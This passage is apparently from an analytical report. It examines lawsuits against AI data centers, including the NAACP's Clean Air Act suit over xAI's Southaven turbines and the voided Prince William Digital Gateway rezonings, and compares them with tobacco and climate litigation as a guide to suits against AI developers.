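Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before building a large new source of air pollution. It has to show by computer modeling that the plant won't push the region's air over federal limits, and install the best available controls. If a company skips these steps and regulators don't act, citizens can sue it after giving 60 days' notice. They can ask for an injunction and civil penalties, which mostly go to the US Treasury.

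Environmental review is a weaker basis for lawsuits than it used to be. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve or fund it, so it doesn't reach a private data center on private land unless the builder needs federal funding or approval, such as a permit to fill wetlands. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board hadn't fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

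All eight justices who took part sided with the board. The majority told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what to study in an environmental review, and held that the agency needn't examine the effects of separate projects. It also held that a flaw in the review doesn't by itself justify canceling the approval. An agency that approves a gas pipeline to a data center can now probably leave the data center's own pollution out of its study.

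*Seven County* doesn't affect state review laws. California's law covers many city and county approvals, and in Minnesota an environmental group has sued several cities over thin reviews of data center sites. Opponents can also challenge a rezoning without relying on an environmental law, because a state court can void it if the county broke its own procedures.

The last route is through the state commissions that regulate electric utilities, where consumer groups can take part in hearings and appeal decisions, usually over who pays for new power plants. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy had said that Meta would cover the cost of powering its data center near Monroe. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that an Entergy executive conceded at an October hearing that ordinary customers could have to pay part of the roughly $20 billion bill, even if Meta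 stays for its full 20-year agreement.

Such proceedings can change how much gets built. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission made new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. The queue of requests at the utility AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, though many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

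xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts and no air permits. That June it gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. About two weeks later the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, or 247 megawatts. The NAACP and a local group appealed the permit, but in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

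By then xAI had put its next turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans on July 25, 2025, and the regulator replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines needed no permit. The regulator called them "mobile" because they would stay on trailers and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

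The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) undercut that position in January 2026 with a rule that, as Jacobs, in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, explains, subjects such turbines to the same Clean Air Act requirements as stationary power plants. SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law group, gave notice for the NAACP in February and sued xAI and a subsidiary in April. The company kept adding turbines:

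| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Legal events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | The state has just declared them exempt |
| December 2025 | 27 (495 megawatts) | None yet |
| April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the suit |
| July 2026 | 69 | xAI agrees with the state to remove them all by July 2027 |

At full output, the first 27 could emit 1,733 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, the main ingredients of smog. The next largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports that the later, larger fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons.

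The Justice Department argued that the federal government controls enforcement of the Clean Air Act and could therefore end the suit. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security" because the military uses xAI's chatbot, Grok. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program found that no court had ever adopted the department's central argument. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that nearly every major federal environmental statute allows citizen suits, so a win for the government would have affected far more than the xAI case.

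On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the law (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). Within days, the government filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

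xAI's own motion to dismiss failed on October 30. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown held that the turbines aren't exempt as mobile sources and that the state's letter didn't bind her. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected its best defense. Its reliance on the letter may still persuade her to lower the penalties.

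Those penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the whole plant counts as one violation, a year without a permit costs at most $45 million. If each of the first 27 turbines counts separately, the maximum is about $1.2 billion. Nvidia estimated in 2025 that data centers cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so one that uses 495 megawatts would cost at least about $25 billion. A company in a hurry might therefore accept even a $1.2 billion penalty to start early. An injunction would deter it more, but no ruling on the NAACP's request for one had emerged by early December.

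xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, is already replacing the temporary turbines. According to the Memphis Flyer, it is building a permanent plant of 1.2 gigawatts, with 41 turbines and a Clean Air Act permit. By the end of August it had shut down 11 of the temporary ones, as Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reports. The suit probably deserves little credit for the permanent plant, since xAI applied for that permit in August 2025, months before the NAACP gave notice. The agreement with the state even gave some turbines five months beyond their original 12. SELC objected in Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* that it allowed another year of illegal pollution.

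The suit has not visibly slowed Colossus 2 either. Harress reports that in the fall Elon Musk announced two more data centers for the site, one due to open by the end of November and the other in December. If Brown ordered every temporary turbine shut off in December 2026, xAI would lose them about seven months before its own deadline for removing the last one.

### The Digital Gateway in Virginia

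The Virginia plaintiffs won much more with a much narrower claim. The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put 37 data centers on 2,100 acres beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park. It would have been the nation's largest data center complex, according to *Virginia appeals court halts data center near Civil War battlefield* (Wittenberg, 2026). Opponents estimated it would need about 3,000 megawatts, several times the output of xAI's first 27 turbines in Southaven.

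In December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing, the county board approved three rezonings by 4 votes to 3. The county's own planning staff had recommended against them, and the board's membership was about to change after an election. Local homeowners and the American Battlefield Trust, which preserves historic land, filed two suits the next month. Residents had many objections to the project, but their main legal argument was that the county had advertised the hearing in newspapers too late and hadn't made the relevant documents available when the first notice appeared.

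Judge Kimberly Irving agreed in August 2025 and voided the rezonings. On March 31, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously upheld her ruling, holding that the rezonings had been void from the start (Boleman, 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). The law firm Williams Mullen concluded that challengers will often be able to establish standing in major land-use disputes. Two weeks after the ruling, the board, which had spent at least $1.6 million on its defense, voted unanimously not to appeal (Development Docket, 2026). The developers, Compass and QTS, had 30 days to ask Virginia's supreme court to take the case, and a ban on clearing the land stayed in place.

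A county can usually correct a defective notice by advertising properly and voting again, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that Irving had ordered this. The suit held up construction for more than two years, long enough for voters to elect board members who doubted the project, and that election made the ruling so damaging. A similar ruling in a county that still wanted the data centers might have delayed the developers by only a few months.

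### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures. It found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, it found that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed. These totals use announced investment, which developers have reasons to exaggerate, and delayed projects may still open.

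The news outlet Heatmap found that at least 25 data center projects were canceled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Counting only cancellations gives a better measure of lost capacity, although some of those projects might have failed anyway for lack of customers or power.

Neither headline total separates court orders from refusals by local boards and withdrawals by developers. Individual cases can be hard to classify because a developer may withdraw after a hostile hearing partly to avoid a lawsuit. Local politics probably contributed more than judges did to most of the cancellations, since a council can refuse a rezoning in one evening, while the Digital Gateway plaintiffs waited 19 months for their first ruling. Harress reports that voters across the country overwhelmingly rejected data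 center projects in the November 2026 elections.

### What a delay does to computing capacity

Suppose the industry's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which is close to recent estimates by the research group Epoch AI. If a lawsuit keeps one site closed and nobody makes up the loss elsewhere, total capacity reaches any given level later than it otherwise would. How much later depends on the site's share:

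| Share of total capacity at the missing site | Setback |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days |
| 5% | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 3 months |
| 40% | Almost 7 months |

One site seldom accounts for more than a few percent of the industry's computing capacity, but a single developer can depend on one campus for a much larger share of its own. xAI is unusually exposed because it has concentrated its computing around Memphis. A delayed site's share of the industry total also shrinks while the suit continues. At this growth rate, capacity would multiply eightfold over the 27 months from the Digital Gateway vote to the appeals ruling, so a site that had been 5% of the total would be less than 1%. When a delayed building opens, its owner can fill it with newer chips.

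Opposition everywhere would matter more than a long delay at one site. If it cut the industry's growth from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, a tenfold expansion would take about 40 months instead of 30. Lawsuits alone are unlikely to do that, but they could contribute by making local governments and lenders more cautious.

Developers can also avoid hostile jurisdictions. xAI found a more accommodating regulator just across a state line, and a company that can't build in Virginia can try Texas. Going abroad is harder because American export rules cover the best chips, but OpenAI and its partners are planning a campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. Generating power on site lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, but exposes it to Clean Air Act suits like the NAACP's.

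The federal government is trying to get data centers built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. The EPA's turbine rule closed xAI's loophole but set limits on nitrogen oxides. In NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, an environmental group calls those limits unlawfully weak. None of these measures would have saved the Digital Gateway, because counties control zoning on private land. Congress could change that, but it would have to override local governments that many members' voters support.

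### What the neighbors want

Most of these plaintiffs do not object to AI itself. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, Robert Tipton, a local NAACP leader, says he wants "strict guidelines" and wants the company to follow them. In a separate appeal against the permanent plant's permit, the NAACP argues that the state should have required xAI to offset the plant's emissions with cuts elsewhere. Southaven residents have also brought a class action over the turbines' noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

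A developer can satisfy nearly all of these demands and still build as much computing capacity as it planned. By the figures in the NAACP's brief, the permanent Southaven plant will emit about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a quarter as much as the first 27 turbines, while producing more than twice as much power. If the NAACP won everything it asked for, xAI would pay penalties and run cleaner turbines, but Grok's successors could be just as powerful. Utility customers mostly want Meta to pay for its own power plants, which Meta can afford.

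The Battlefield Trust is an exception, because no filter or payment would restore the land beside the battlefield. It wants the county to work toward "a conservation solution" there, so it has less reason to settle for a smaller or quieter campus. But it has no reason to object if the same data centers are built in another county.

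## What tobacco litigation achieved and what carries over

People who expect lawsuits to change the whole AI industry usually have tobacco in mind. For most of the 44 years before 1998, the largest American cigarette makers paid nothing to anyone who sued them over smoking. That year they agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to give up some of their best-known advertising.

### Three waves of lawsuits

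Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, after laboratory studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The companies answered that nobody had proved the link and that smokers had chosen the risk. Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, counts more than 200 claims up to the early 1990s, and EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker* counts more than 300 by 1988. Neither source found a claim among these that had made a company pay.

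The second wave began in 1983, when Rose Cipollone, who was dying of lung cancer, sued Liggett and two other companies. In 1988, four years after her death, a jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it found her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law requiring warnings on cigarette packs blocked some of the family's claims, so the companies could use a safety measure as a defense. The family could still pursue other claims, including fraud, but couldn't afford to continue and dropped the case.

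Mississippi started the third wave of tobacco litigation in May 1994, when it sued to recover what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Its theory was that even if the smokers had accepted the risk of smoking, the state had not. Rabin thinks this theory was shaky because the companies owed the state money only if they were responsible for the smokers' illnesses, which again raises the question of whether the smokers were to blame. No court settled the point because no state's case reached a verdict.

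The companies settled anyway, largely because of their own documents. Whistleblowers had leaked some to reporters and Congress, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained millions more pages in discovery. The documents showed executives privately discussing nicotine's addictive power and how to attract teenagers. Later plaintiffs reused them. Rabin describes a California smoker's lawyer who assembled 790 damaging documents. The judge admitted ten, and the jury awarded $50 million in punitive damages, more than twice what the plaintiff had asked for.

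The number of states mattered too, and forty had sued by summer 1997. If the companies had an independent 90% chance of winning each case, their chance of winning all forty was about 1.5%. The American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco* explains that states risked little by joining, because private lawyers paid the expenses and bore the loss if a suit failed. Those lawyers eventually earned billions of dollars in fees. A nationwide class action for up to 40 million addicted smokers failed in 1996, when an appeals court found that it raised too many individual questions.

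### The 1998 settlement and the racketeering judgment

The companies first settled with the four states closest to trial, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, for a total of $36.8 billion. Mississippi got more than it had asked for, according to *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2009).

A much broader national deal had failed. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes the resulting 1998 bill. It would have authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco, set aside $2.5 billion a year for prevention, and made the companies pay up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking didn't fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. In return, the companies wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages. When later drafts dropped that protection and raised the payments, the companies withdrew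 and the bill died.

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the remaining 46 states settled for what they could get without Congress. The companies agreed to make payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States, and the payments shrink almost in proportion to sales. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and paid placement in films, and had to put their litigation documents on public websites and pay for anti-smoking advertising. In exchange, the states dropped their claims, but individual smokers could still sue. In Florida, where smokers could rely on an earlier jury's finding that cigarettes were addictive and caused disease, they won 71 of 105 trials from 2009 to 2013.

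The federal government brought its own suit in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organized crime. It sought $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled that remedy out in 2005. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She banned labels such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered corrective statements on five topics. A later opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, lists the topics, which include the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. Appeals and arguments over wording delayed the first statements until November 2017.

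### How much less people smoked

The National Association of Attorneys General says the settlement has had "a profound effect". It notes that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. But teenage smoking was near its peak in 1997, so starting from that year makes the decline look larger. Higher taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes during the same period may also have contributed.

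The adult figures are less dramatic. The smoking rate fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 24.7% in 1997 and 9.1% in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). It fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year both before and after the settlement, but the yearly decline as a share of the remaining smokers doubled, from about 1.7% to 3.6%.

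The settlement's own effect is easiest to see in cigarette prices. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, calculate that the state settlements cost the companies about 40 cents a pack in 1999, while the average price rose by 73 cents. Economists usually assume that a 1% price rise cuts cigarette sales by about 0.4%. On that basis, Gruber, Hartman and colleagues (2002), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, expected the manufacturers' first increase, 45 cents or about 20%, to cut sales by 8%. Sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the advertising limits would have no effect, because the restricted kinds of advertising made up less than a tenth of the companies' marketing and the companies could spend the money elsewhere.

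Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, used national data from 1990 to 2002 to isolate the effect of the settlements. They estimate that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking rates by 5% among people aged 21 to 64 and by 13% among those aged 18 to 20 or over 65, mainly by raising cigarette prices. If a quarter of adults smoked, a 5% cut would mean that a little over one adult in a hundred quit or never started smoking.

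Taxes later raised cigarette prices much more than litigation did. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*, a study of Minnesota, puts the price rise after the state's settlement at 76 cents a pack. Federal and state taxes then added $3.87, so the settlement accounts for about a sixth of the combined increase.

Rabin gives most of the credit for the decline in smoking to public information, smoking bans and taxes, and calls the role of litigation "highly visible but limited". He concedes that the documents may have turned the public against the industry and made those taxes and bans easier to pass. That would make the settlement more important than the price studies suggest, but nobody has measured this effect. Gruber and colleagues estimated that even the direct effect, through longer lives in Massachusetts, would be worth about $65 billion by 2025,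 roughly 15 times the payments the state would receive.

### The states as partners in cigarette sales

The settlement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, and most of it went elsewhere. In fiscal 2026, states expect $7 billion from tobacco settlements and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They are spending $728.6 million on prevention, less than a quarter of what federal health officials recommend. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) found that states that received more settlement money per person tended to have weaker tobacco control.

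The payments depend on cigarette sales, so critics say the deal made states partners in the cigarette business. Some states also borrowed against future payments. In 2002, Washington State sold 29.2% of its payments to the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which used them to back bonds. The conflict of interest became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10 billion over "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before appealing. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and many attorneys general supported its request for a smaller bond.

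The criticism that the settlements gave states a stake in smoking is fair, but states already had one through taxes, which now bring in twice as much as the settlements. States raised those taxes anyway, 21 of them in 2002 alone, though many needed the revenue.

The companies did well after the settlement. Sloan and colleagues found that $100 invested in tobacco stocks at the start of 1999 was worth $162 by the end of 2002, compared with $112 in similar industries and $73 in the S&P 500. The settlement had removed the threat of ruin, and since every major company faced the same new cost, all of them could raise prices without much fear that a large rival would undercut them. They lost some market share to discount brands. To limit these losses, the settlement pushed states to charge companies that hadn't signed, including new ones that had never deceived anyone. Viscusi and Hersch object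 that the deal was in effect a national cigarette tax that no legislature had voted for.

### How AI compares

By 2026 the comparison was common. A column in April had the title *AI’s ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment Is Coming* (2026). After Florida sued OpenAI in June, Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, traced the legal strategy from cigarettes through social media to chatbots. The two industries differ in most of the ways that mattered to the tobacco suits:

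| Feature | Cigarettes in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of causation | Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer | No comparable figure for any injury |
| Internal knowledge | Private research and public denials for decades | Some internal warnings, but also many published ones |
| Victims | More than 400,000 deaths a year | Dozens of private suits |
| Social benefits | Mainly the pleasure of smoking | Help with work, study, health and research |
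| Pace of change | Much the same product for forty years | New models every few months |
| Concentration | A few companies sold nearly all cigarettes | A few companies lead, but anyone can download a somewhat weaker model |
| Political support | Strong allies in Congress, then a collapse in public trust | Support from the Justice Department, suits from states led by both parties |

The states' way around proving individual causation fits AI well. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death suits will be decided case by case on causation. If a product makes a disease 20 times as likely, it is responsible for 19 of every 20 cases among its users, so it probably caused any particular one. Nobody has measured chatbots' effect on suicide, but suppose a chatbot made it 20% more likely among its heaviest users, so that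 1,200 of them died instead of 1,000. The chatbot would be responsible for only one death in six, and no family could win on those statistics alone. A state could claim the public cost of the extra 200 deaths without showing which deaths the chatbot caused.

A developer would have a better answer to such a claim than the cigarette makers had. Viscusi had estimated that smoking saved the public a net 32 cents a pack, because smokers died before collecting much of their pensions. Mississippi called that argument "ghoulish" before the companies had made it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT also persuades some people to see a doctor or call a crisis line, and that a state has to prove net harm.

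The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* argues that the analogy depends on whether discovery shows that OpenAI's leaders understood the risks before they released the product. Such evidence is necessary but probably not enough. The tobacco documents were so damaging because they contradicted decades of denial, whereas AI developers publish long descriptions of what their models might do wrong. Knowledge of a danger can still prove negligence, but to prove fraud on the scale of tobacco, plaintiffs would need internal messages that contradict a specific public claim, such as a promise to parents that teenagers' accounts are safe.

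Coordination among states also carries over. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called it a public nuisance. At least ten states are now suing the company, still far fewer than the forty that had sued the cigarette makers by 1997. The public costs they could recover are much smaller so far, although August's Meta settlement shows that states can win billions even when the harm does not include hundreds of thousands of deaths.

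The price effect, which produced most of the measured benefit, doesn't carry over. Any drop in smoking improves public health, so even a badly designed fee saved lives. A fee on chatbot subscriptions would discourage homework and programming as well as dangerous conversations, and it would do little about a model that could help design a pathogen, since a single user could cause that harm. It would also push some customers toward free models from developers that no state could charge. If the payments rose with a developer's sales, the states would again profit from the growth of the industry they were trying to restrain.

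One advantage of spreading payments over future sales is that a company can promise far more than it could pay at once. That could matter to OpenAI, because Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) raises the possibility that the suits could bankrupt the company. But bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. Rabin thought that bankrupting the tobacco companies would hardly have affected the supply of cigarettes, and a bankrupt AI developer's creditors could sell its models to a company with fewer scruples.

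Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) compares chatbot lawsuits to opioid litigation rather than tobacco litigation. Chatbots are more like painkillers than cigarettes, because painkillers help many people and badly harm some. States had also learned from the 1998 tobacco settlement by the time they reached a $26 billion settlement with four opioid companies in 2021, which reserved at least 85% of the money that went to states and local governments for dealing with the epidemic. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly reserve money for independent testing. It could also revive the best idea in the failed tobacco bill by tying penalties to results, at least for harms that can be counted.

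The psychiatrist Allen Frances argues that lawsuits are likely to be the most powerful force for reforming AI companies, as he thinks they were with tobacco. Rabin gives more credit to legislators and health officials. Viscusi and Hersch do trace the law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes to the failed bill, and so to the states' lawsuits. But Congress passed that law in 2009, 15 years after Mississippi sued, and cigarettes had changed very little in that time.

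## What climate litigation achieved and what carries over

Climate suits are a better guide than tobacco to suits over AI catastrophes, because most of the harm the plaintiffs want to prevent is still in the future. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries, including 249 filed in 2025. They work at the Grantham Research Institute in London, which has tracked the field since 2017. These are the types that matter most for AI:

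| Aim of the suit | Filed 2015–2025 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Make a government strengthen its climate policy | At least 163 | 18 wins and 31 losses in countries' highest courts |
| Make a company cut its emissions | At least 25 | No order has survived appeal |
| Make a company pay for climate damage | At least 43 | No awards |
| Punish misleading climate claims (greenwashing) | At least 226 | Plaintiffs won more than 65% of decided cases |

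### Suits against governments

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, sued its government in 2013 for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from the UN's scientific panel on climate change, and the government had earlier accepted that rich countries needed to cut at least that much. The judges held that every country must do its share, rejecting the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter.

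The Netherlands narrowly met the target, with help from the pandemic. Iannuzzi's *From Court to Policy* cites a 2023 analysis by the legal scholar Benoit Mayer, who found that the government's measures seem to have moved emissions elsewhere rather than reduced them. If a Dutch coal plant closes, for example, a German one may supply the electricity instead. A court order restricting AI training in one country could likewise move the training to another.

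In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a group of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heat waves. The court held that governments must calculate a national carbon budget or an equivalent, and set targets consistent with keeping warming to 1.5°C. It left the choice of measures to Switzerland. Two months later, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

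In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that states have legal duties to cut emissions and to regulate private companies. The opinion isn't binding, but a Dutch court drew on it in January 2026 when it ordered the government to protect the Caribbean island of Bonaire from climate change. The government has appealed the ruling.

The results of American climate cases have depended heavily on what the plaintiffs asked for. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines. The state's supreme court struck down the law in December 2024 because Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment. Legislators responded within months by limiting these reviews in other ways.

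The 21 young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* wanted much more. They sued in 2015 for a federal plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions under a judge's supervision, and never got a trial. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that judges had no power to order such a plan, and the case ended in March 2025 when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it. The nonprofits' request that a California judge freeze frontier AI is closer to *Juliana* than to *Held*, although they are suing companies in state court.

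### Suits against companies

In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie won a court order in The Hague requiring Shell to cut its worldwide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers burning its fuel. Shell won on appeal in November 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no consensus on the percentage that a single oil company must cut. They also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would help, since Shell could comply by giving up some of its fuel trade to other companies.

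Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in June 2026. It has also filed a second suit over whether Shell may keep investing in new oil and gas fields. A judge could forbid such investment without setting a percentage for emissions cuts, although Milieudefensie also seeks cuts from 2030 to 2050 in that suit.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE in 2015 because a melting glacier threatened to flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protective measures, matching its estimated share of global emissions. A German court dismissed his claim in May 2025, after the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. The judges accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for damage in another country. But the Oregon teacher's expert also estimated a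 1% risk, so the teacher might do no better in Germany.

Newer plaintiffs have avoided Lliuya's problem by suing over disasters that have already happened. Pakistani farmers are suing RWE and a cement company over the 2022 floods, and more than 100 Filipinos are suing Shell in London over a 2021 typhoon.

American cities, counties and states have filed more than 30 suits against oil companies, many of them alleging that the companies deceived the public. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. The companies moved the case to federal court, but judges there sent it back to state court, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023 (The Denver Gazette, *Finger pushing*, 2025). Colorado's supreme court let the suit proceed in 2025. The US Supreme Court then agreed to take the companies' appeal and heard arguments on October 5, 2026, before the case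 had gone to trial.

The companies, with the Trump administration's support, argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act prevent states from applying their own law to global emissions. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Elena Kagan asked, "Where's the text for that?" Brett Kavanaugh seemed more receptive to the companies and pointed to a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Justices on both sides also asked whether they could decide the case yet, because Colorado's courts haven't finished with it.

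Samuel Alito has recused himself, so the remaining justices could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The Court had not ruled by early December. Mondaq's *Supreme Court grants certiorari in Boulder climate case* predicts a decision by mid-2027.

If the Court accepts the constitutional argument, OpenAI could argue that Florida has no power over a training run in another state. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would help AI developers much less, since no comparable federal law covers AI safety. Claims about what a company told a state's own consumers would probably survive either way.

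Greenwashing suits succeed more often because plaintiffs don't have to link a company's emissions to a particular flood. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by overstating its commitment to carbon neutrality while it expanded oil and gas production. But a company can comply with such a ruling by changing only its advertising. Plaintiffs also sometimes lose. An Australian judge held that the gas company Santos hadn't misled investors about its climate plans, and ordered the shareholder group that sued to pay Santos's legal costs. The group has appealed.

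### What researchers have measured

In *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, Sato, Gostlow and colleagues (2023) examined whether climate suits affected share prices. They collected 108 suits from 2005 to 2021 against 98 companies listed in the US or Europe. For each filing or significant ruling, they compared the company's returns on the day before, the day itself and the day after with the returns that the market's overall movement would predict.

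Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% more than expected after a climate lawsuit was filed or a court ruled unfavorably. For the largest fossil fuel producers and other big emitters, the drop was 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an unfavorable ruling. Sato and colleagues found no significant effect before 2019. They estimate that an unfavorable ruling cost a company $360 million in market value on average, compared with about $3 million to defend a major lawsuit. A few giant companies strongly influence the $360 million average.

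The effect is small enough that other researchers have missed part of it. Dulak and Gnabo (2024), in *Climate Litigation and Financial Markets*, studied 77 filings and 19 unfavorable rulings over the same years. They found that filings didn't lower the defendants' share prices, and that rulings affected the losing company but not others in its industry. That is discouraging for strategic plaintiffs, who want the rest of the industry to take notice.

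A 0.41% fall would take $4.1 billion off the value of an AI developer worth $1 trillion, but it would be small compared with the fall of more than 9% in Anthropic's shares within days of its listing. Share prices also can't show whether a company changed its behavior, because investors may expect it to pay damages and carry on as before.

Researchers have better evidence that rulings change policy. Setzer and Higham list Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that reformed their laws after losing in court. Germany's constitutional court found the country's climate law inadequate in spring 2021, and by summer legislators had moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. However, an election due that September also gave politicians a reason to act quickly.

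South Korea's constitutional court ordered the legislature to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049 by the end of February 2026. The legislature missed the deadline, but the ruling influenced the country's separate target for 2035, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs thinks that target would otherwise have been weaker. In New York, a judge ordered the state's environmental agency to issue overdue climate regulations. The agency appealed, and the governor is now pushing to weaken the state's climate targets.

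Some of the clearest physical effects come from suits over single projects. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled that planners must count the emissions from burning a well's oil. Drilling at the site then stopped, and developers later abandoned a coal mine elsewhere in England. Suits against data centers work in a similar way.

None of this shows how much the lawsuits reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody can observe what the Netherlands would have emitted without Urgenda, and abandoning a mine in England may lead to more mining elsewhere. The win rates also depend on where plaintiffs chose to sue and what they asked for, so an AI plaintiff with a new legal theory shouldn't expect to win 65% of the time. Researchers counted a case as a win if they judged the court's decision good for the climate, whether or not anyone carried it out.

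### What AI plaintiffs have instead

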